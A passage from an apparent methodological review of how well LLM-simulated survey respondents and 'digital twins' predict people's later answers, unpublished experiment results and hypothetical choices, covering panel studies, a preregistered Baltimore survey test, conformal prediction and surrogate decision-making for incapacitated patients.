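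| 2006–2010 | Bush, Bush, Obama | not meaningful | 0.10 |
| 2008–2012 | Bush, Obama, Obama | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 2010–2014 | Obama, Obama, Obama | 0.57 | 0.65 |

In the first panel, two answers about Bush were almost useless for predicting an answer about Obama. In the second, the more recent answer was nearly the only useful one, because it was the only earlier answer about Obama. When the president stayed the same, people's opinions looked about as stable as they did on other subjects.

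A twin that used a person's 2008 answer as its prediction for 2010 would often have been wrong, even if the person's loyalties had not changed. The person's party would have been a better predictor than the earlier answer, provided the model also knew who was in office. Questions about whether the government spends too much have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the spending itself changes.

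### Predicting a later wave for the same people

The best way to test how well a simulation holds up over time is to build it from a person's old answers and compare its answers with the same person's newer ones. Kim and Lee's backcasts and forecasts don't do this, because each survey round in their data had different respondents. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closer in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* They used the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households, and simulated 500 people for each of two tasks.

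The panel has recurring core questionnaires and one-off surveys on particular subjects. In one task, the model received a person's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 and predicted the same person's answers to the core questionnaires in 2023. In the other, it received answers to core questionnaires from before 2023 and predicted answers to one-off surveys in 2023 and 2024. The table shows the share of predictions in the first task that exactly matched the person's answers.

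| Information about the person | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Plus a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| Plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to the target questions | 53.1% | 53.4% | 51.0% |

Years of earlier answers raised the models' scores only about two points above what they achieved with background facts. The gain was larger for predictions of the share of a population choosing each option. Jia and colleagues measured the distance between the real and simulated shares with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical. For GPT-5.4, the divergence fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.375 with background facts and 0.306 with the most relevant earlier answers.

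Simulated answers were closest to real ones on questions about family, religion, politics and values. Jia and colleagues suggest this is partly because such views are stable and partly because background facts reveal a good deal about them. Matches were least common on questions where people's answers varied most and for people with unusual patterns of answers.

This study scores individuals at a later date, but it can't show how much accuracy the models lost because time had passed. The known answers and the targets came from different types of questionnaire, so the subject often changed along with the date. A model predicting answers from 2021 with the same one-off surveys might have done just as badly. Jia and colleagues also didn't compare the models with a retest, or with the simplest forecast, which is that people will repeat their previous answer to the same question.

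The study also does not test predictions beyond the training cutoff, although *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* cites it as such a test. The 2023 "cutoff" is the date where Jia and colleagues split the survey data. The three models are much newer, so their training text can include the events of 2023.

Jia and colleagues found no earlier study that combined a representative panel, personal survey histories, predictions of the same people's later answers and checks beyond the population's averages. Their study has a single dividing date, so it does not show how accuracy changes over one, five or ten years. Researchers could test this with a panel that repeats its questions. They could give a model each person's answers from one year, have it predict that person's answers to the same questions in several later years, and compare its errors with those from repeating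 the old answers.

### Repeated questions after the training cutoff

The Baltimore survey shows how strong that simple forecast can be for a population. Its researchers gave GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, the answers that 1,271 residents gave that year and had it simulate their answers for 2026. Six of the questions, about trouble with transport, turned out to be identical to ones the residents had already answered. According to *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, every simulated resident with a valid 2025 answer gave that answer again.

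This worked well for the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 2026 averages differed from those of 2025 by no more than 0.03. Across 44 questions that the survey asked in both years, the rank correlation between the two years' averages was 0.98. That correlation is across questions rather than people, and is unrelated to the 0.98 in the example of attitude change. The survey drew a new sample in 2026, so it can't show how many of the original residents would have given the same answers again. The model also added nothing on the six transport questions, because copying the previous year's results would have given the same forecast.

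A longer series comes from the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity organisation that regularly surveys people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had seven models simulate the survey results for 2017 to 2019 and 2021 to 2025. For each year, they asked each model for the percentage of respondents who would choose each option, and they repeated every request ten times. They included GPT-3.5-turbo because its training text ends in 2021, before several of the surveys.

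Agreement with the real percentages was low in every year and for every model. It was no better for surveys from before the training cutoffs than for later ones. Each model gave much the same answers when asked again, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the errors. The models also didn't track year-to-year changes in the real results.

Training cutoffs may still matter, because the models were inaccurate even for years that their training text covered, which left little accuracy to lose. The result is evidence against the models having memorised the published reports, since memorisation should have made them more accurate for the earlier years. It doesn't measure how well the models predict individuals' answers, because the SANS reports give only percentages and the simulations had no information about any particular respondent's earlier answers.

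Security work also changes gradually, so it is an easier test of a simulation than a sudden event. A fair test on COVID-19 would take a model whose training text ends in 2019, give it people's answers from that year, and score how well it predicts what the same people later said about lockdowns and vaccines. Today's models can't be tested this way because their training text covers the pandemic, and if a model from 2019 failed, the cause could be its general weakness as much as its lack of information about later events. To test current models on sudden events, researchers would have to record the models' predictions now and wait for such an event.

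## Predictions made before the answers exist

A model may predict a published study's result correctly only because the result was in its training text, so a researcher who tests it only on published studies can't tell recall from prediction. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, for example, showed a well-known default effect in the classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, as would be expected if they were recalling the published result.

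A model can also do well on published studies it has not memorised, because journals tend to publish experiments that worked. If it always expects the researchers' hypothesis to hold, it will be right about most of them. Success rates on published work are therefore hard to interpret, and they do not show how well a model would do on an experiment whose outcome nobody had written about. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran 156 psychology experiments from leading journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 78% accuracy on published field experiments in economics.

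One way to rule out recall is to test the model on studies whose results were not public at its training cutoff. This works only if the developer reports the cutoff correctly and the results had not already circulated in a preprint or a talk. A stricter way is for researchers to choose a model, a prompt and a scoring method, generate the predictions, and deposit everything with a dated registry before anyone collects the data. This prevents the model from having seen the results, and the researchers from trying many prompts and reporting only the best one.

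Neither method stops the model from using general knowledge, and neither is meant to. If a model correctly predicts opposition to a new tax because people have opposed similar taxes, it has still made a real prediction.

### Experiments with unpublished results

The largest test on unpublished studies is by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects.

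The team used GPT-4 to simulate each experiment with invented participants rather than digital twins of the real ones. The model received a participant's profile, including age, education, ethnicity, sex, party and ideology, along with the text that one experimental group had read and the question that followed. It then answered on the study's scale. The team repeated this for many profiles and for each group, and took the difference between the groups' average answers as the predicted treatment effect.

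The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version released as a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues in 2024, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies. In the 2026 version, the correlation stayed high for studies not published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff, so recall can't be the main explanation. The higher figure for unpublished studies doesn't mean that new studies are easier to predict, because the two sets may differ in how large and how varied their effects are.

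The model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that combining the two was more accurate than either alone, so the model and the people must have made partly different mistakes. He also notes that the predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, which the correlation doesn't show because it ignores scale. If every predicted effect were exactly double the real one, the correlation would be a perfect 1. But if a message moved opinion by 3 points, the prediction would be 6, and predicting no effect at all would be no further off. A forecast like this can help someone choose between two messages, but not decide whether either is worth sending.

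The exaggeration varies, so halving every prediction would not reliably correct it. Simulated effects were two to three times the human ones in the 156 published experiments, and the exaggeration was typically greater in Park and colleagues' five. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz.

The model was less accurate on a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same outcome, such as a dozen messages that all encourage people to get vaccinated. The differences between such interventions can be small, which may be why they were harder to rank. Pooled expert forecasts were again about as accurate as the model's.

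A smaller study reached a similar result without simulating any participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to forecast 24 effects from a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions, using data that were unpublished at the time. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. All 24 effects are group-level results from one experiment.

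*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "heuristic" for attempts to show that simulated and real behaviour are interchangeable. A high correlation on 70 past experiments is support of this kind. It means that simulations will probably predict the next American survey experiment well, but it is much weaker evidence about an experiment in another country or one that measures what people do instead of what they answer.

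### Registered predictions for a Baltimore survey

The Baltimore Area Survey interviews a new sample of adults each year in Baltimore City and the separate Baltimore County. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* registered its predictions on July 8, 2026, after the survey's organisers had settled that year's questionnaire and before the interviews began.

The simulated residents are the same 1,271 that repeated their 2025 answers about transport. GPT-4.1 simulated each one from the real person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The team chose GPT-4.1 because it did better than six other models in a trial on the 2024 survey. The real 2026 survey included 1,161 residents.

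The main test covered 22 questions that the team had classed as new to the 2026 survey, on subjects such as local shops, travel, housing and plans to move. For each question, the team registered the model's predictions for the average answer on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance (a measure of spread), and the gaps between groups of residents. For satisfaction with neighbourhood businesses, for example, the model predicted an average of 0.55, a variance of 0.03, and answers 0.65 standard deviations lower in the city than in the county. The actual figures were 0.55, 0.07 and 0.48.

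The team wanted to know whether simulations could help survey designers choose between draft questions, so they scored how well the predictions ordered the questions. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one exactly and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

To estimate how far sampling noise limits this score, the team randomly split the 2026 respondents in half, ranked the questions separately in each half, and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the results, and its last column shows the limit for a noise-free prediction, calculated from the team's formula.

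| Ranking of the questions by | Model and all respondents | Model and half the respondents | One half and the other half | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Gap between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gap between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
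| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

As with test-retest agreement, a good prediction can correlate more strongly with one half of the respondents than the other half does, because the prediction has no sampling noise of its own. For the gap between conservatives and liberals, one version of the model, fine-tuned on answers from the 2024 survey, correlated 0.47 with half the respondents, while the two halves correlated 0.35 with each other.

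The limit in the last column allows for this. If *r* is the correlation between the two halves, the reliability of the full sample is about 2*r* / (1 + *r*), and the highest correlation a noise-free prediction can reach is the square root of that. For conservatives and liberals, *r* is 0.35, so the reliability is 0.70 / 1.35, or 0.52, and the limit is 0.72. Both formulas are approximate for rank correlations.

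The model did best on the comparison between city and county, where it predicted the ranking from one half of the respondents almost as well as the other half did. On employment it did about as well as the other half, but that comparison is noisy because only 51 unemployed people took part. The two halves' average answers agreed almost perfectly, so nearly all of the gap between 0.71 and 1 is the model's error.

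The spread of answers was harder to predict because the simulated residents were too alike. Their answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real residents, and all 1,271 said they never cycled. Fine-tuning the model on 100 earlier respondents raised the correlation between predicted and actual spread from 0.31 to 0.44. Copying the variance of the most similarly worded question from 2025 did about as well, at 0.43.

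One reason the team gives for the failure on political ideology is that conservatives and liberals in Baltimore hardly differed on questions about windows and shops, with an average gap of 0.15 standard deviations. Small gaps make the ranking noisy, but a score of up to about 0.72 was still possible. The model's score of 0.08 is very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.56.

After the survey, the team discovered that their code had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. They recalculated the predictions from the same stored answers, without using any 2026 data. The correction raised the correlation for average answers from 0.62 to 0.71 and for employment from 0.43 to 0.57, but lowered it for ideology from 0.36 to 0.08. The employment result passes the registered threshold only after the correction. Readers can compare both sets of predictions because the team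 had deposited the originals.

### Order, direction and size

A good ranking can hide large errors on single questions. The predicted average was within 0.10 of the real one for 14 of the 22 questions, and the typical error was 0.06. But the model predicted that 85% of residents would say they walked a few times a week, and only 16% gave that answer. It also predicted that most people who moved would stay closer to home than they said they would. The full distribution of simulated answers differed reliably from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions.

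Most of the large errors were about things that vary from street to street, such as how many neighbours people know by name or how easily they could find a similar home. The simulated residents were also too well informed. In a separate question about 11 neighbourhoods, 4% of them said they knew nothing about one called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents.

The group results mostly reflect the direction of each gap, meaning which group gave higher answers. When the team repeated the analysis using only the size of each gap, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.48 for city and county, from 0.68 to −0.05 for race, and from 0.57 to 0.07 for employment. The model could often predict which group would give higher answers to a question, but except for city and county it could not predict which questions would show the widest gaps. It would not have helped a survey designer find the questions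 that best separate Black and white residents.

### How new the questions were

The 22 questions were new to different degrees. Nine, including those on fear of deportation and trust in Johns Hopkins University, had never appeared in any form. Three had appeared with different answer options. The team classed the other ten as absent from the 2025 survey but present in 2024, so the training text could have included their earlier results.

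The model did no worse overall without those ten questions. On the remaining 12, the correlation for average answers rose from 0.71 to 0.80, and the correlations for city against county and for employment also rose, to 0.92 and 0.75. The correlation for race fell from 0.68 to 0.58. With so few questions, differences of this size could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the model was relying on old Baltimore data.

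It wasn't simply copying related answers either. The team predicted each new question's average from the 2025 question with the most similar wording, and the correlation was only 0.22. Using the average of all 2025 questions in the same module gave 0.19. These baselines are crude, since the nearest match for a question about how often people drive was one about how often they go to church, and the answer scales did not match. A survey expert's guesses would have been a stronger comparison.

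Baltimore residents' average answers to repeated questions hardly changed between the two surveys, so changes in the city don't explain the errors. The ranking of those questions by the spread of their answers also correlated 0.89 between the two years.

One of the 22 questions was an exception. It asked whether the resident had opened a window in the past 24 hours, and the team counted it among the ten new questions although it had also been in the 2025 survey. Every simulated resident repeated the 2025 answer, so the model predicted that 64% had opened a window. In 2026, only about 38% had. Repeating last year's answer works for trouble with transport, which lasts, but not for a question about a single day.

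Other recent surveys can serve as a weaker version of the same test. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) covers a national survey from January 2026, which Pew simulated with digital twins in March and April using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were unlikely to recall such recent results, but the predictions still came after the answers. The appendix lists 23 questions on which at least one model came within five percentage points of the real answers on average, sorted by whether GPT-5.1, Claude or both did so. The two models often succeeded on different questions, and without the real answers Pew could not have known which model to trust on each one.

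### Averages and individuals

All of these tests score averages, gaps between groups or the order of questions, and a simulation can get these right without predicting any particular person's answers. Shuffling the answers among simulated residents who share an area, race, politics and employment would hardly change the Baltimore scores.

Even a perfect prediction of group gaps is of very little use for predicting individuals. Real city residents were 0.48 standard deviations less satisfied with local businesses than county residents. If a share *q* of the sample lives in the city and the gap is *β* standard deviations, where people live explains *q*(1 − *q*)*β*² of the variation in their answers. About 60% of the sample lived in the city, so where people lived explained 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.48², or 5.5%, of the variation. Predicting the exact area average for every resident would give a correlation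 across people of 0.24 between predicted and real answers.

Predicting averages may not require any information about the respondents. Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one from a psychiatric manual and one from an astrology textbook, and estimate the average answer to each question before 600 people filled them in. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that the estimates correlated 0.71 with the real averages for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. GPT-4 also estimated which answers would go together, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.69. The researchers caution that such results don't show that a questionnaire measures differences between people.

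That 0.71 happens to equal the Baltimore figure for averages, and the Baltimore model had 258 answers from each person it simulated. The two tests used different questions and answer scales, so the match doesn't show that the 258 answers were useless. To test whether the answers helped, the Baltimore team would have needed to register a second set of predictions from the same model, given only demographic facts or no information about the person.

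The Baltimore study could not score predictions for individuals, because the 2026 survey went to a new sample. Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, some of them new, come closer to a full prospective test, because they scored each twin against the person it simulates. A full test, which is still missing, would also deposit every twin's answers before that person had given any.

Such a test needs a panel that returns to the same people. The researchers would build a twin of each member from earlier answers, and register the predictions of the twins and of a demographics-only baseline for questions that nobody had yet answered. The same members would then answer those questions, ideally with a retest two weeks later. The score would be the correlation across people on each question, or the individual gain. With 1,000 returning members, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03,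 so even a correlation of 0.2 on a single question would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

The same procedure would not work for an individual's response to an experiment, because each participant reads only one version of the material and nobody can observe how she would have answered after reading the other. It works well for the groups in an experiment, and the Baltimore team points to a benchmark by Jan Pfänder that scores predictions of a megastudy's results made before anyone has seen them. Registered tests also stay useful longer than a fixed benchmark. Later models may have been trained on a survey's results once they are online, but the next round has new questions.

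## Checking answers to hypothetical questions

Registered tests work because people eventually answer the question. But many questions for a digital twin are about situations the person isn't in, and some of those will never have a real answer.

A researcher can check a prediction of how a woman will vote next May by waiting for the election. How she would vote if her party merged with its main rival is a hypothetical question. The researcher can ask her today, and if the merger happens, her vote will show whether the prediction was right. How she would vote if she had grown up in another country is a counterfactual question. Nobody can ever observe the answer, and she can only guess at it because she has never lived that life.

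Researchers can check a simulation's answer to a hypothetical question against what the person says they would do or against what they would actually do. Most tests use the person's statement because it takes only a few minutes to collect. But people make systematic errors about themselves, and a simulation that predicted their statements perfectly would repeat those errors.

### Why nobody can observe an effect on one person

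Suppose a researcher wants to know whether reading an article would make a man support a carbon tax. The effect on him is the difference between his opinion after reading it and the opinion he would have had at the same moment if he had not read it. He either reads it or doesn't, so the researcher can observe only one of these opinions. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

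Asking him before and after is a good substitute when only ten minutes pass and nothing else happens, but it works badly for the effect of ten years of parenthood, because much else changes in that time.

Experiments avoid the problem by comparing groups. Suppose researchers give the article to a random half of a large sample, and 70% of the readers support the tax, compared with 60% of the others. The article raised support by 10 points on average, but the result doesn't show whose opinion it changed. It may have persuaded 10% of people to support the tax and turned nobody against it. Or it may have persuaded all 40% who would otherwise have opposed the tax and turned another 30% against it, which would also leave 70% in favour.

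A simulation may list the people an article persuaded. No experiment can check that list directly, but researchers can test a weaker prediction about a group. If the simulation predicts that the article persuades only young people, for example, they can compare young readers with young non-readers.

### Waiting for a hypothetical to become real

Some hypothetical situations become real for some people. A researcher could build twins of everyone in a panel and ask each twin how the person it simulates would view unemployment benefits after losing their job. When some of those people do lose their jobs, the researcher could compare their views with their twins' answers. The same method would work for illness or parenthood. The Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which has interviewed the same people over 50 about every two years since 2004, would suit questions about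 retirement and illness.

The most direct check compares the prediction with what the person thinks once they are in the new situation, but it needs a large panel. If 3% of 2,000 members lose their jobs in a year, the researcher has 60 cases, and the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.13. A true correlation of 0.2 would then be hard to distinguish from zero.

The people who provide the answers are also a selected group. Most parents chose to have children, so twins that correctly predicted their views after they became parents might still be wrong about people who never wanted children. The check also compares the twin's prediction with the person's later opinion, which reflects everything else that happened in the meantime.

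Researchers could save time by testing simulations on events that have already happened to panel members. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that such tests often amount to explaining known patterns after the fact, because a model may recognise an event from its training data even when names and dates have been removed. That risk is greater for an election or a pandemic than for one person's redundancy in a dataset with restricted access.

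### Assigning the circumstances at random

In a randomised experiment, researchers can compare the treatment effect the simulation predicts with the real one. This checks whether the simulation responds correctly to a change in circumstances, as well as whether it reproduces people's usual opinions.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* applied the check to 16 experiments on judgement biases from the Twin-2K-500 panel. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the effects found in the real participants. For all models but one, the sunk cost effect (people's tendency to carry on with something because they have already spent money on it) went in the wrong direction. When asked about a vaccine, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused it, compared with roughly 45% of people in typical studies.

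A simulation that passes predicts the average effect correctly in that experiment, which is evidence that it would do so in similar experiments. But researchers can only run some kinds of experiment. They can assign people to read different texts, but not to have a child, fall ill or grow up in another country. A simulation that correctly predicts how people react to a story about unemployment may still be wrong about how being unemployed would affect them.

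### Changing one detail in a prompt

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that when one detail in a prompt changes, the model also changes details that the prompt doesn't state. This is a problem for the most natural way of asking a model a hypothetical question, which is to change one detail and compare the answers.

Suppose a shop that normally sells a bottle of cola for $2 wants to know what would happen if it charged $4. Real shoppers would see that the rival brand still costs $2 and remember what they paid last week, so many would refuse. A model given only the sentence "The price is $4" lacks this information. In the text it learned from, a $4 cola usually appears in an expensive shop where that is a normal price and the rival brand costs nearly as much, so the simulated customer may well buy it.

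Gui and Toubia tested this with 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. They gave GPT-4o mini the current price and asked it to fill in a missing fact about the situation. The higher the current price, the higher the price the model said the customer had paid last time, even though today's price can't affect a past purchase. As the current price rose, the model also gave a higher price for a competing product and more days before the product expired.

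They then asked 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price. As the price rose, the share who said yes fell, as expected. The share of yes answers from the model first rose with the price and then fell.

The prompt can be read as a question about what customers do when the price happens to be $4, written P(buy | price = 4), or about what they would do if someone set the price to $4 and left everything else alone, written P(buy | do(price = 4)). The correct answers differ, so even a better model that gives one answer to the prompt must get at least one of the questions wrong.

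Gui and Toubia tried to fix the problem by adding details to the prompt, but this had side effects. Giving the simulated customers demographic profiles helped somewhat. When they also fixed the competing product's price in a test with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than its rival and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers are less attentive to prices. In another test, they started with 14 demographic facts and added traits such as financial literacy and risk aversion until there were 30. The error fell at first and then rose, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to anything the prompt mentioned.

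Gui and Toubia's remedy is to describe the experiment to the model. Their revised prompt tells the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's answer. It also explains that the researchers drew the price at random from a given range and that the customer saw only one price. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. Some of the improvement may come from the new role, since the original prompt told the model to be the customer.

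Revising the prompt cut GPT-4o mini's average error in the predicted share of buyers from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. Fine-tuning the model on people's real answers about other kinds of products helped far more, reducing the error to 0.134 with the original prompt and 0.113 with the revised one.

The same problem affects questions about a person's life. *Psychometric Comparability* gives the example of telling a model that someone is 65, which may lead it to assume retirement, poor health and a different income as well. If the prompt says that a woman has lost her job, the model may treat her as the kind of person who tends to lose jobs. A long interview with her leaves the model less to invent about her, but just as much to invent about her new circumstances. A researcher could add that her employer closed and dismissed everyone, so that the loss has nothing to do with her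 own qualities, but the model might then assume a local slump. The researcher has to decide whether the slump is part of the question.

If a question asks what a woman would be like had she grown up in another country, the answer depends mostly on details the question leaves out. Her language, schooling, religion and friends would all have been different, and no experiment can determine which of them to hold fixed.

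Models can also react too little to a change in circumstances. *Psychometric Comparability* used answers that Americans gave during the COVID-19 pandemic and varied the dates and events in the prompt. Most models usually recognised the dates when asked, but giving them the right date and context did not consistently make their predictions more accurate.

### Checks that don't use the person's own answer

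When the person's answer doesn't exist, researchers can check whether the simulation agrees with other evidence, such as a second source of data. Kim and Lee did this with the Roper polls. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated SHARE participants from France, Germany and Spain, using about 175 of each person's answers. They asked the simulations questions about money from a Eurobarometer survey, run by the European Commission, and compared the simulated and real results for each country.

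On whether people check that they can afford something before buying it, the simulations with survey answers were closer to the Eurobarometer results than those with only demographic facts. Neither kind matched the results on how long people could cover their living expenses without their main income. The comparison is loose because the SHARE participants were all over 50, while the Eurobarometer covered everyone over 18. It also checks only the distribution of answers, not individual answers.

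Garzón and colleagues also tried to reproduce a study of retirement saving without access to its participants' individual answers. In the original, the effect of people's tolerance for risk depended on how much they thought about the future. The richer simulations also showed an interaction between the two factors, but in the opposite direction. Anyone checking only whether the factors interacted would have counted this as a success.

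The team did not have the original answers, so it examined how varied the simulated ones were. On the questions about the future, 90% of the richer simulations gave a unique pattern of answers, compared with 57% of those built from demographic facts. But simulated answers can be varied and still be matched to the wrong people.

Another check is to ask the same question in different words. If a twin predicts that a man would accept a job abroad and then, after a trivial rewording, that he would refuse it, at least one prediction is wrong. Garzón and colleagues found that the distribution of answers about the chance of reaching a certain age changed when the model had to choose from multiples of ten instead of giving any number from 0 to 100.

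Passing this test is weak evidence, though, because a model that gives the same answer for everyone is perfectly consistent. People are also sometimes inconsistent, so a good twin should be too. In one of the 16 experiments on the Twin-2K-500 panel, describing the same choice in terms of gains or losses should have changed people's willingness to take risks, but the twins based on DeepSeek's models were equally cautious either way.

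Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is right if the models make unrelated mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. They therefore agree 58% of the time, and when they agree they are right 84% of the time (0.49 / 0.58). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 70% of the time.

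Models trained on much the same text often share a prior, so they make the same mistakes. In one task from the Twin-2K-500 experiments, the best strategy was to bet on the more likely outcome every time. All the models' twins chose it, but only 30% of the people did. Counting how many models agreed would have given high confidence in a prediction that was wrong for most people.

A last option is to measure accuracy at several short distances and extend the curve. Suppose the correlation between predictions and answers is 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. If it falls by 0.05 at each step, it will be 0.05 at a distance of 10. If it falls by a tenth of its value at each step, it will be 0.19. At a distance of 3, the two curves differ by only 0.005, which is too little for an ordinary survey to detect, so choosing between them requires an assumption. Extending either curve also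 assumes that accuracy declines smoothly. In Kim and Lee's results, accuracy hardly changed with the number of years to the nearest answers, but it dropped sharply when the model had no answers to the question from any year.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a single prediction into a range with a known chance of containing the true answer. It works even if the model is inaccurate and nobody understands how the model works. For a twin that answers questions on a scale from 0 to 10, the steps are as follows.

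1. Collect some questions that the person has already answered and that played no part in building the twin.
2. Have the twin predict each answer, and record how far it misses. Suppose there are nine questions and the misses, in order of size, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4.
3. Choose how often the range should contain the answer, for example 80% of the time. Multiply that by the number of questions plus one, and round up. Here, 10 × 0.8 is 8, and the eighth smallest miss is 3.
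4. Have the twin predict the new answer, and go that far in both directions. If it predicts 6, the range is from 3 to 9.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its miss is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the range contains the answer. Ties can only raise that chance. The range is still valid for a poor twin, but it is wide, and a range from 3 to 9 is little help in making a decision.

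The 80% guarantee is an average over many sets of questions, so the chance for any particular question may be higher or lower. More importantly, the guarantee depends on the new question being drawn in the same way as the test questions. Suppose the nine test questions were ordinary survey questions, the new one is hypothetical, and the twin's misses on hypothetical questions are twice as large. The typical misses are then 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8. Only five of the nine are within 3, so a range that should contain the answer 80% of the time would contain it about 56% of the time, and the researcher couldn't tell this from the calculation.

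Statisticians can correct for some differences between the test questions and the new ones. If a larger share of the new questions are about politics, statisticians can give the twin's errors on political test questions more weight when estimating its accuracy on the new set. This requires some political questions with known answers, and it assumes that the twin's errors on political questions are about the same size in both sets.

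For hypothetical questions that people can answer, a researcher could ask several hundred people and calculate the misses from their replies. The range would then cover what the next person would say about the situation, which may differ from what that person would do in it. Counterfactuals have no answers from which to calculate a miss, and the term λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can't be calculated for them for the same reason.

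### Patients who can no longer choose

Doctors have faced these difficulties for decades. When a patient is in a coma or has advanced dementia, doctors in many countries ask a relative to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a counterfactual question, what the patient would decide in this situation if able to, and the moral claim that the decision should follow the answer.

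Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain why nobody can confirm what a patient who has lost the ability to decide would have chosen. The patient may have left no record and may die without regaining that ability. Even a patient who recovers may answer differently than they would have before, because the illness has changed them.

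Researchers therefore test relatives on hypothetical questions. For example, they ask a healthy person, "If you were in a coma after a stroke, would you want doctors to restart your heart?" and ask a relative to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. The relatives were right about 68% of the time. Relatives the patient had chosen did no better than those the law would appoint, and talking about treatment beforehand did not help.

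Later evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median accuracy of 71% across studies (range 33% to 100%). It includes a study in which earlier discussion was associated with higher accuracy.

Shalowitz and colleagues also compared relatives with a rule that uses no information about the individual. The rule, based on American opinion surveys, predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the scenarios where the comparison was possible, which were easier than average, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. Like many digital twins, the relatives knew a lot about the person but were no more accurate than a good guess about people in general.

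High agreement can hide poor prediction. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who said yes for everybody would have done better. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement, was only 0.18 for this scenario and −0.02 for the worst of the four. This may be why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no better than chance, which otherwise seems to conflict with the figure of 68%.

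Relatives' own wishes can also affect the choices they make for someone else, somewhat as a model's prior affects its answers. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

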